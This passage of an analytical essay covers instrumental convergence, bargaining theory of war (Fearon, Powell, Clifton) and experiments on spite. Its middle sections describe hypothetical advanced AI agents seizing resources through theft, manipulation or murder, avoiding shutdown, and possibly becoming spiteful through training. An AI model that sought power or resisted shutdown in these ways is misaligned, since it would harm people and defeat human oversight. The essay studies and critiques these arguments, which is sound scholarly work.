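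1. The second agent must prefer W to B. Suppose it doesn't, and let Y and Z be two outcomes of which it prefers Y. Compare a gamble that almost certainly gives B, but has a tiny chance of Y, with one that almost certainly gives W, but has the same tiny chance of Z. The first agent prefers the gamble with B if the chance is small enough. The second agent prefers it too, because B is at least as good as W and Y is better than Z. That is a pair they rank the same way, which we assumed doesn't exist. So we can set *v*(W) = 1 and *v*(B) = 0.
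2. Take any outcome X and write *x* for *u*(X). The first agent is indifferent between X and a gamble G with probability *x* of B and otherwise W. To the second agent, G is worth 1 − *x*. If X were worth anything else to the second agent, it would strictly prefer either X or G. Mix a tiny chance of B into the option it prefers, and the same tiny chance of W into the other. The first agent was indifferent and now prefers the option with B. The second agent still prefers that option if the chance is small enough. Again they agree, so *v*(X) must be exactly 1 − *u*(X).

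Changing the zero points and units of the two functions gives the general formula. With only two outcomes, as with the odd and even pebbles, opposite rankings are enough. With three or more, the numbers must match the formula exactly. If they don't, there is some pair of gambles where both agents prefer the same one.

Dividing a fixed good can put people's preferences in strict opposition. If two people split $100, and each cares only about their own share and values every dollar equally, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. But if each extra dollar matters a little less than the last, as it does to most people, both prefer an even split to tossing a coin for the whole sum.

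The situation changes more if either of them can burn the money. Burning it leaves both with nothing, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them something. Every destructive fight, by definition, destroys something each side values, so agents capable of one share an interest in avoiding the destruction, unless each counts the other's losses as gains, as the spiteful players do.

### Do most ends call for the same resources?

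Agents whose ends are different but not opposed could leave each other alone if they needed different things, but money, land and energy are useful for almost any purpose. If most ends give an agent reason to gather these without limit, most agents will compete, even if their ends are unrelated. Much of the recent debate concerns artificial agents, whose ends could vary far more than people's.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason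 to break into computers and rob banks. If others already have the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of ends in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest end might not limit the resources an agent wants. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that it had done so. Each check would add less confidence than the one before, but the agent would carry on if it could get the resources without sacrificing anything and had no better use for them.

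Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They divided a universe into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. It values the final state of each region separately, adds up the values and picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose the agent doesn't care about the state of one region, but can extract resources there while recovering whatever it uses, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. They call this kind of extraction a "cheap lunch". Every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region, because leaving it alone would give up the gain elsewhere and achieve nothing. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference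 that the region's state could make to its total.

In their toy example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit for a unit of energy, which ruins that digit permanently, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If a region has no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert, the agent burns every digit in that region, or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one. In either case, anyone who lived there and liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

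### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Resources can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing them, a distinction that can get lost in these arguments. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, points out that being a billionaire would help with many ends, but most people don't try to become one because the attempt would take time they would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. An agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, since this would delay the delivery.

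Agents also have several ends at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help with many goals. Still, Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. An argument that agents will seize resources despite enormous harm to others has to show that they have no such concerns, or only weak ones. The model of regions allows for such concerns, since an agent that cares enough about a region may do best to spare it. The two sides disagree about how much weight agents would give these concerns, and a theorem about means cannot settle this because it depends on the agents' ends.

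To avoid guessing an agent's ends, Gallow gives every way the world could turn out an independent random value, spread symmetrically around the same average. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, because each set of desires that favours one has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. But when the agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that allow it more choices later.

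Gallow finds no general bias towards resources or survival. Suppose an agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, other things being equal, because many more plans begin with playing than with stopping. A preference for having more choices can therefore work against staying alive.

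A reader of Gallow's draft objected that technology and resources give an agent more control over what happens later, so acquiring them early would serve most random ends. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans begin this way, which favours them, but such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and it is hard to know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that plans should not be compared in pairs. Suppose one plan does without better technology and 99 begin by acquiring it. Each plan is equally likely to win a comparison with any other, but the best of all 100 is probably one of the 99. The reader also proposed a case with no uncertainty, in which technology makes each later action more powerful without adding to the number of actions. Neither bias would then apply, but the reader still expected technology to be worth having,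 though this depends a little on how the random ends are picked. On either view, the result depends on what the world is like as well as on the agent's rationality.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They modelled an agent moving between states of the world and proved that, if one move leads to a larger set of options than another, most ways of shuffling the values of the states make the larger set at least as attractive. Being shut down leads to a single state that never changes, so "most" agents in this sense avoid it. Thorstad replaces that single state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents would enter the network and never leave. That prediction may seem silly because an agent might see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another,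 in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what it will do.

### Power over what others want

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over final outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, an agent with random ends is more likely to choose the position with the larger range. If the extra gambles extend the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

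Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where it has a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position an agent would consider more powerful without knowing how easily it is satisfied. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict rather little where many agents limit each other's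 power.

Even an agent that wants power may not want to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with whatever any of the others suggests. Any one of them can get any pizza by suggesting it, so by this definition they all have absolute power at once. They would lose it if they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, because one friend could then have the final say only if the others did not. Control over an outcome is scarce, like Hobbes's farm, only among agents who already disagree about that outcome.

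When one agent wants resources that another holds, the value of taking them also depends on whether the holder can defend or destroy them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent would trade for resources only while trading gained it more than taking them by force. They say their model can include other agents only if the first agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where those agents live. The model does not cover how those agents would plan against the first. Bostrom also allows that the case for unlimited acquisition may weaken when an agent competes with others of similar power.

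## If fighting is costly, is there always a deal both sides prefer?

When one side tries to take resources that the other can defend, both lose something. Despite these losses, people who studied war did not find it puzzling for a long time. They treated a strong enough motive, such as land, status or empire, as an explanation. But most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest, so such a conflict cannot be enough to cause a war. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how political scientists came to ask why two sides that fought did not instead agree on roughly what the war would have given them and avoid the losses.

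The best-known version of the argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he showed that under very broad conditions there is a deal that both states prefer to war. Many scholars had assumed that rational states could find themselves without one.

### Dividing $100

Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. If they care only about how much money they can expect to end up with, fighting is worth the same to both:

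0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

This $30 is each person's reservation value, the least they will accept instead of fighting. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 to fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because a fight would waste $40 that the two could otherwise share.

The general case works the same way. Suppose A and B dispute a prize, and a deal gives A a share *x* of it. For each side, getting the whole prize is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs *c*A to A and *c*B to B.

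1. War is worth *p* − *c*A to A, so A prefers any deal in which *x* is larger than that.
2. B wins with probability 1 − *p*, so war is worth 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. A deal leaves B with 1 − *x*, which is better than war if *x* is less than *p* + *c*B.
3. Both sides therefore prefer any deal in which *x* lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. As long as both costs are above zero, there are always such deals, and one of them is to give A exactly the share *p*.

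A change in relative strength moves this range but does not eliminate it, though a deal that both sides prefer to fighting may be very bad for the weaker one. If A's chance of winning the $100 rises to 90 percent, A will insist on more than $70. War is now worth −$10 to B, who would rather hand over the whole $100 than fight.

The model measures each side's costs relative to how much that side wants the prize. If A wants it so badly that ten thousand deaths hardly matter by comparison, *c*A is close to zero and A will concede almost nothing. This narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting but doesn't eliminate it.

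### Why expecting to gain does not explain a war

Even when both sides expect the benefits of war to exceed the costs, there can be a deal that both prefer. In the example, each side can expect to win $50 and pay $20. Suppose the money would come from an oilfield that neither side can drill while the dispute lasts. Both now get nothing, so war would leave each $30 better off, but agreeing to drill and split the proceeds equally would leave each $50 better off. The common explanation that both sides go to war because they expect to gain from it is therefore incomplete. Rational sides would fight only if they had also failed to reach any of the deals that both preferred to war.

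The same is true when only one side is dissatisfied. Suppose A has $10, B has $90, and each could expect to end up with $30 after a war. A would gain by fighting, but if B gave A $25, A would have $35 and B would have $65, so both would be better off than if they fought.

Fearon made a similar objection to the argument that wars happen because there is no world government to prevent them. The lack of a government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose something so costly when they could negotiate. Even a war that the winner is glad to have fought is inefficient, because both sides would have preferred the same result without the destruction. If both sides know in advance that war will be costly, what prevents them from reaching an agreement that avoids it? Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle.

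### Three assumptions

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability that A would win. If each side is certain of its own victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Smaller disagreements may still leave room for a deal. If each side thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each wants at least $45, so an even split works. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance, each wants at least $55, and no split satisfies both.

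Fearon also assumed that neither side likes risk for its own sake. An agent that dislikes risk will accept a smaller share to avoid war. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that $25 is worth half as much as $100, and the war costs each side 0.2 on this scale. War is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each side, so each prefers any share above $9 to war. Now suppose both sides like risk, and the value of a share is its square. War is still worth 0.3, but $50 is worth only 0.25. Each side now wants at least $55, so there is no split that both prefer to war. Fearon doubted that many leaders had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception.

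The remaining assumption is that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Only one of two princes can sit on a throne, and each may prefer an even chance of winning it by force to giving it up. Fearon thought that indivisibility was rarely the real obstacle, since states can link one dispute to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The sides can also draw lots for a prize they can't divide. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars with each other.

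### A lottery with the odds of the war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) builds on the idea of a lottery to show that there is a deal both sides prefer even without the assumptions about risk and divisibility. Suppose A and B both want a territory that they cannot divide. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Suppose they instead hold a lottery that gives A the territory with probability *p* and B the territory otherwise. The lottery is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, so both prefer it to war. For example, if A has a 60 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the value, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A instead of 0.48, and 0.4 to B instead of 0.32.

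The lottery also works for the two gamblers. No split of the $100 satisfies them both, but tossing a coin for the whole sum is worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.3 for the war, because it keeps the risk they enjoy and avoids the cost of fighting.

Powell compares this to two firms disputing a contract. If each has about the same chance of winning in arbitration as in court, both should prefer arbitration because it is cheaper. The argument does not depend on the details of the court case or the war. However complicated the fighting is, it gives each side some chance of getting the prize, and a lottery can give each side the same chance.

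### Almost any pair of ends

The argument holds whatever the two sides are fighting over. A war is a gamble between outcomes that each include some destruction. Imagine a second gamble with the same outcomes and probabilities but without the destruction. If both sides prefer each outcome without the destruction, both prefer the second gamble. This requires only that an agent likes a gamble more when every possible result improves. That principle is weaker than the independence condition, and people who reject independence in Allais's example do not violate it.

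This argument doesn't require the two sides to be selfish, want sensible things or have anything in common. The two people who want odd and even numbers of pebbles on the beach can't compromise on the number. But if they are evenly matched and fight over it, each has a 50 percent chance of success and a good chance of broken bones. A coin toss would give each the same chance of success without the injuries, so both would prefer it if they mind broken bones at all.

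Even fanatics can prefer a lottery to a war. Suppose two religious leaders each want a holy site so much that they would not give up any chance of getting it, however small, for any amount of money or number of lives. These preferences violate the continuity condition. But if each leader would rather not lose followers when the chance of getting the site is the same, both prefer a lottery with the war's odds to the war itself. Their ends still matter, because this is the only lottery both will accept. Any other odds would give one leader a worse chance than war, and that leader would fight. Agents who are willing to trade some chance of the prize for safety have a range of deals to choose from.

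So completely different or even directly opposed goals do not by themselves explain why two agents would accept the destruction of a fight. The lottery is a real alternative only if both sides dislike that destruction, agree on the odds, and can rely on each other to honour the result.

### Disliking the destruction

An agent who enjoys fighting, or who is pleased by the other side's losses, may not want to avoid the destruction. The lottery must also introduce no new harms. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that pride or ideology can rule out settling a dispute with a coin. People who would die for a shrine may think that tossing a coin for it would defile it. They may therefore prefer the war, even though the coin toss would avoid the deaths.

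### Agreeing on the odds

For a lottery to replace the war, the two sides must agree on each side's odds of winning the war, because they will both see the same odds in the lottery. If each believes it would probably win the war, a fair coin toss will look like a bad deal to both. They might both accept a harmless trial that each expected to turn out as the war would, such as a perfect simulation, but usually no such trial exists.

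Theorists differ on whether rational agents can disagree in this way. Fearon followed the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents should reach different beliefs only if they have different information. Smith and Stam (2006) instead defended a model in which two nations start with different beliefs about who would eventually win, and this difference can lead them to fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, had criticised that model. They showed that agents who start with the same beliefs can come to disagree if they have different information. In their example, there are six equally likely possibilities, and A wins the war in numbers 1 and 2. The true one is number 2. A knows only that it is 2 or 6, so A gives itself a 1/2 chance of winning. B knows only that it is 2, 5 or 6, so B gives A a 1/3 chance. Fey and Ramsay think that tracing disagreement to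 information explains more. They argue that saying nations fight because they started with different beliefs is much like saying they fight because they like to.

This is a good reason to look for hidden information before blaming a war on different starting beliefs, but it does not show that consistent agents must have the same starting beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences take the probabilities as given and do not specify what an agent's starting beliefs should be.

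### Honouring the result

Once a lottery has been held, the loser has nothing but may be as likely to win a war as before. In the throne example with even odds, accepting the loss is worth 0 to the loser and fighting is worth 0.3. Unless something prevents it, the loser will fight, and the winner can foresee this. Powell concludes that the real obstacle in disputes over indivisible prizes is that the sides cannot bind themselves to accept the result.

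An agreement to divide the prize is easier to keep than an agreement to hold a lottery. Baliga and Sjöström show that if A gets the share *p*, each side continues to prefer its share to war, provided that the sides agree on the odds, neither likes risk and there is no advantage in attacking first. Neither then has to trust the other's promise, because neither would gain by breaking it. Powell's lottery therefore extends Fearon's result to indivisible prizes only for agents who can make binding agreements.

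The difference is clearest when one side's survival is at stake. In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) mention leaders who want to eradicate another religion, and say there may be no agreement that would satisfy them. In principle one exists, because the threatened population could agree to a lottery with the same chance of destruction as the war. But nobody would expect people who lost such a lottery to let themselves be killed.

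### What has to go wrong

The existence of a better deal does not guarantee that rational agents will find it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, used Fearon's work to ask when advanced artificial agents would fight. The analysis applies to any agents that maximise expected utility. According to Clifton, such agents fight only if at least one of four things is true:

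- One side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and cannot or will not reveal it.
- At least one side cannot credibly commit to a peaceful settlement.
- The sides fail to coordinate on the same settlement, for example because they have made incompatible commitments.
- The fight is not costly to at least one side, so there is no outcome that both prefer to it.

Clifton believes that the full version of this list is complete, except for "a few implausible edge cases". The argument starts with agents who have no private information, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can use a shared lottery. By a known theorem, any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone can then be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, at least one of these conditions must fail. If an efficient equilibrium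 exists and the agents fight anyway, they must have settled on a worse equilibrium or misjudged each other's strategies.

Clifton's main addition to Fearon is the failure to coordinate. Fearon assumed that rational agents would choose an efficient equilibrium if there was one. An example from Baliga and Sjöström shows why this is a substantial assumption. Suppose two players simultaneously announce their demands, and each demands the whole $100. Neither can do better by demanding less, because the other's demand leaves nothing, and each would rather fight than get nothing. War is therefore an equilibrium, even though an even split is one too. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, likewise found that fully informed states could fight in equilibrium when peace was also possible. Powell considers this a weak explanation of war without a theory of why the agents would end up in the worse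 equilibrium. That is a fair demand, but consistent preferences do not rule out the worse equilibrium.

The list seems to leave out fights caused by open disagreement about who would win. Clifton calls agents rational if they maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs, so rational agents can start with different beliefs. Suppose each side openly believes that it would win, neither is hiding anything, and both could keep any promise. They may still fight at a cost to both, and none of the four causes clearly applies. To fix this, Clifton would have to either assume that rational agents start with the same beliefs or add open disagreement to the list.

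Disputes between more than two parties pose another problem. Jackson and Morelli describe three equally strong countries, any two of which could easily conquer the third. No matter how the three divide their resources, at least one has a third or more, and the other two can gain by attacking it.

Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, found the same difficulty within a single society where everyone has full information and the society can commit to paying any group. Suppose five groups of equal size can divide a prize, or any one of them can fight the rest for it. In one version of Ray's model, a group that fought would have a 1/3 chance of winning and would spend effort worth 1/9 of the prize, so it could expect 2/9. Small groups do well for their size because each member stands to win more and so tries harder. To keep all five groups from fighting, a division would have to give each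 at least 2/9 of the prize, which adds up to more than the whole, so no single division prevents every fight, even though for each possible fight there is a division that both sides would prefer.

Ray presents this as conflict despite perfect commitment. But in the model, society can commit to making payments while no group can commit to not fighting, so Clifton could count it as an inability to commit. Jackson and Morelli also list wars in which leaders expect the glory and others bear the losses. These fit the list if the leader is the agent, because the war may not be costly to the leader. A country run by rival factions may not fit at all. Even if each person's preferences are consistent, their votes can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, and a country with such circular preferences has no utility function to maximise.

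The list is easier to defend if "inability to commit" covers more situations, but the term then explains less. Powell warns that it could become a "catch-all label" if it refers to a different process in every war. Some binding contract, signed early enough, could have prevented almost any costly fight between rational agents, so an explanation has to identify the promise that one side could not make and show why the other could not rely on it.

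## Which ends make a settlement hard or impossible?

What an agent loses by fighting depends on what it wants. If one side would lose nothing it values, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to a fight. Few ends rule out every deal, but many narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept. Clifton calls these "conflict-prone preferences" and argues that they make the other causes of fighting more dangerous. When the range is narrower, a smaller mistake about the other side's strength or demands is enough to start a fight.

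### High stakes

In the dispute over $100, a fight costs each person $20. If they dispute $10,000 instead and a fight still costs each of them $20, each expects $4,980 from fighting and will accept any larger share. The range of splits both will accept is still $40 wide, but it has shrunk from 40 percent of the prize to 0.4 percent.

When the stakes rise but the cost of fighting doesn't, even a small disagreement about the odds can prevent a settlement. If a fight would cost each person $20, both could believe they had a 69 percent chance of winning a $100 prize and still prefer an even split. But if the prize is $10,000 and each puts their own chance at 50.3 percent, each wants at least $5,010, and no split satisfies both.

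Patience can raise the stakes too. If the prize pays $100 a year for a hundred years, and both people care as much about the last year as about the first, they are disputing $10,000, while the fight costs them $20 once. People who think they hold a piece of land for all their descendants, or for God, may look even further ahead. Conversely, Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain by defeating each other, their costs are high relative to the prize even if a war would do little damage.

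### Spite

A spiteful agent counts another agent's gains as bad in themselves. To see how this affects the bargaining range, suppose A subtracts *s* times B's payoff from its own, and B subtracts *t* times A's. As before, *x* is A's share in a deal, *p* is A's chance of winning a war, and *c*A and *c*B are the costs of war.

1. A deal is worth *x* − *s*(1 − *x*) to A, and war is worth *p* − *c*A − *s*(1 − *p* − *c*B). A therefore prefers the deal if *x* is larger than *p* − (*c*A − *s* *c*B)/(1 + *s*).
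2. A deal is worth 1 − *x* − *t* *x* to B, and war is worth 1 − *p* − *c*B − *t*(*p* − *c*A). B therefore prefers the deal if *x* is smaller than *p* + (*c*B − *t* *c*A)/(1 + *t*).
3. The width of the range is the difference between these limits, which simplifies to (*c*A + *c*B)(1 − *st*)/((1 + *s*)(1 + *t*)).

Let *s* and *t* both be 1/2 in the $100 example. The fight costs A $20, but it also costs B $20, which pleases A as much as a gain of $10, so A's net cost is only $10. Conceding a dollar to B now costs A the equivalent of $1.50, because A loses the dollar and also dislikes B's having it. So A will give up at most $10/1.5, or $6.67, of the $50 it would expect to win in a fight. The same is true of B, and the range shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. Goodwill widens the range. If each valued the other's dollar at 50 cents, each would prefer any split to a fight, even one that gave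 it nothing.

The range closes when *st* reaches 1, for example when each side values a dollar the other loses as much as a dollar it gains itself. If only A is spiteful, *t* is zero and the width is (*c*A + *c*B)/(1 + *s*), which is positive however large *s* is. At *s* = 2, A insists on at least about $57, and B will still accept A getting up to $70. A's spite gives B a worse deal, but both still prefer a deal to a fight.

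That deal has to be feasible, though. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning and *s* is 4. A then insists on more than $102. B expects to lose $10 in a fight and would pay up to $110 to avoid it, but there is only $100 to divide. Unless B can find more than $2 elsewhere, they will fight. If A cared only about B's losses, no amount of money would help, because any deal that B preferred to war would be worse for A.

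A spiteful agent may also reject a lottery with the war's odds, because it may want the destruction if most of it falls on the other side. Suppose the odds are even, a war would cost A $10 and B $50, and only A is spiteful, with *s* at 1/2. A would rather fight than toss a coin for the $100. The two could still agree on a split that gives A more than $60.

### Wanting to come out ahead

An agent that wants to do better than its rivals can behave spitefully without ill feeling. Two people who care only about the gap between them act as if *s* and *t* were both 1, so they gain nothing by avoiding a loss that falls equally on both, as in the game with the caps.

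The range of acceptable settlements widens as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a third person, C, stays out of the dispute, and A and B each want to be as far as possible above the average of the other two. B makes up half of the average that A wants to beat, so a dollar lost by B is worth 50 cents to A. That makes *s* and *t* 1/2, and the range is again about $43–$57. In a group of *n* people with this aim, the weight is 1/(*n* − 1). With eleven people, it is 1/10, and the range is about $34–$66. If two people fight, everyone else gets ahead of them, so people who want a high rank in a large group have good reason to settle.

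### How selection can favour spite

Competition can produce spiteful agents for a similar reason. If two agents each have 10 units of wealth, and one spends 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's, they are left with 9 and 7. The spiteful agent is poorer, but its share of the wealth has risen from 50 to 56 percent. If the next generation has a fixed number of places, and agents fill them in proportion to their wealth, the spiteful type will spread.

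If the same two agents are in a population of 101, the attack leaves the spiteful agent with 9 units while 99 bystanders still have 10, so the spiteful agent's share of the places falls. In a population of *n*, spending *k* to destroy *d* improves an agent's position relative to the average of the others only if *k*/*d* is less than 1/(*n* − 1). Selection therefore favours such attacks mainly when a few agents compete for a fixed number of places. It can also favour them in a large population if each agent competes mostly with its neighbours. If there is room for every agent that does well, harming a rival only leaves the attacker with less. When two spiteful agents attack each other, each ends up with 6 units and neither has gained on the other.

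Clifton cites work on the evolution of spite by the biologist W. D. Hamilton and others, and suggests that AI training might also produce spite. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit from lowering its own score as long as it lowers the others' scores more.

### What people will pay to harm each other

Economists have looked for spite by letting people destroy each other's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The participants first won money by betting. Two in each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, could bet more and also received a gift, so they had about £11 on average when the others had about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy the others' money anonymously, for 2 to 25 pence per pound depending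 on the session. Nobody could gain money by doing so, yet 62.5 percent of the participants paid, and on average a participant lost 48.7 percent of their earnings this way.

The price gives some idea of how strong the motive is. Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy a pound acts as if *s* were at least 1/4. If *s* were 1/4 for both people in the $100 dispute, the range would still run from $38 to $62. It would close only if each were willing to pay a pound to destroy a pound. The participants did not have to dislike each other to pay. In a group of four, someone who only wanted to beat the average of the other three would have an *s* of 1/3, and would have paid every price that Zizzo and Oswald charged.

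Many participants also seem to have objected to unfairness. They tended to destroy at least as much of the richest person's money as of the next richest person's, and those who had received no gift seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had. This matters for bargaining because someone who objects to an unfair division may accept a fair one, while a spiteful person wants compensation for the other's share even when it is fair. Other participants may have destroyed money because they expected others to destroy theirs. *Fear the evil eye* describes an experiment that weakened this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen person's decisions, and almost half of the participants still paid to destroy money.

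In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove unfairness as a motive. They paired 40 students at Tilburg University, paid them to evaluate magazine advertisements, and gave both partners the same expected pay. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's income, at no cost and for no gain. Students did this in 8.5 percent of decisions when the partner could see who was responsible, and in 39.4 percent when random losses helped hide it. In the second case, the amount they destroyed had no noticeable connection with their own pay or with how much they had just lost, which counts against both envy and revenge as motives.

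Destruction was free in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, so the faintest ill will or boredom would have been enough to cause it, though they concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that people in one study destroyed significantly less when they had something else to do. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, ran a better test by charging people a fifth of the damage they did and having each pair play only once. About a quarter of the participants paid when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, and a tenth when it could not. Of those who paid when chance could have been blamed, 56 percent expected their partner to do the same to them.

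Fear seems to explain much of the destruction. Jeon and Mago describe a game by Abbink and de Haan in which two people build up earnings, and either can pay to wipe out the other's and leave them unable to retaliate. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In two other experiments where the victim could not strike back, 11 and 15.5 percent of people still destroyed money. A minority therefore seem to harm others for its own sake, while many more do it out of fear of what others will do. Removing the danger would stop the frightened people, since harming others is not one of their ends.

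*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed others' money in about 30 percent of cases, and on average they destroyed 20 percent of what they could. They did it less often when others could observe them and when the procedure for setting incomes was fair.

Circumstances seem to affect how spiteful people are. In a field experiment by Prediger and colleagues, 40 percent of herders from poorer areas of southern Namibia paid to reduce another person's income, against 23 percent from areas with more resources. Chuah and colleagues found that people who had lived through the civil war in Aceh, Indonesia, were more likely to destroy money, especially when it belonged to someone from another ethnic group. If the war caused this, one fight can narrow the bargaining range in the next dispute. Groups,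 whose decisions matter most in wars, may be more spiteful than individuals. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues found that destruction rose from about 4 to 13 percent when people decided in groups, where nobody could tell who was responsible. It fell markedly when the group had to discuss and justify its choice.

### Liking the gamble or the fight

Two people who both like risk may reject every split of the $100, though they would still accept a lottery. If only one of them likes risk, there can be splits that both accept. Suppose A values a fraction of the money at its square, B values it at face value, and war is worth 0.3 to each. A accepts $55 or more, and B accepts any split that gives A at most $70. Fearon compares a leader with a strong taste for risk to a compulsive gambler who will eventually lose the state. A leader who stakes everything on a coin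 toss five times has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving, so such leaders should be rare, though one of them can do enormous damage before losing.

Fearon's argument also has an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose A would pay $30 for the honour or excitement of a fight that costs it $20. Fighting is then worth $60 to A, so A wants at least that much to stay at peace. B, which doesn't enjoy fighting, will still let A have up to $70. The range of settlements both would accept closes only if their combined enjoyment is worth at least the $40 that the fight costs them. Even then, a sporting contest might give them what they enjoy at less cost, unless they value the danger itself.

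Clifton calls another possible end "unforgivingness". An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. If A is unforgiving and will accept only $65, an ordinary agent who knows this will give A the $65. But if B is also unforgiving and also wants $65, they will punish each other forever. Neither is bluffing or regrets the result, though they may look like negotiators who have made rash threats. Clifton thinks that pure spite and this extreme unforgivingness are both unlikely.

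### Goods that nobody may trade

Sacred places are a more familiar difficulty. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) argues that sites revered by rival groups cannot be divided because of how believers experience the sacred. At Ayodhya in India, competing claims by Hindus and Muslims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. Failure to settle who would control the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, in Jerusalem led to clashes in 2000. According to the summaries of this research in *holy places*, rival groups can share small folk sites, but coexistence is "only possible where it matters the least". But Hassner also describes successful compromises over important sites, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

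Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often the real obstacle to a settlement. He gives the example of the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian war, in which the two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king. Presumably nobody suggested it, because it would have broken too many conventions for the public to accept. European princes once bought, sold and divided land, but nationalism made this much harder for their successors. Fearon concludes that the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics. It still matters for a study of ends, because leaders cannot treat a piece of land as something with a price if enough people want it never to be sold.

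People can also divide control of a place without dividing the ground. One side might run a holy site while the other polices it, with agreed hours for prayer. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* gives a more optimistic view of disputes over sacred land, based on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion. Dividing control works if each side wants access or safety, but it doesn't satisfy people who want the other side to acknowledge that the place is theirs.

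A binding promise to honour Powell's lottery would also fail to satisfy people who regard agreeing to a lottery as a betrayal. Suppose that consenting to any deal over the $100 is as bad for each side as losing $25. An even split or a coin toss is then worth $25 to each side, while a fight is still worth $30. Each side would need at least $55 to accept a deal, so no deal satisfies both.

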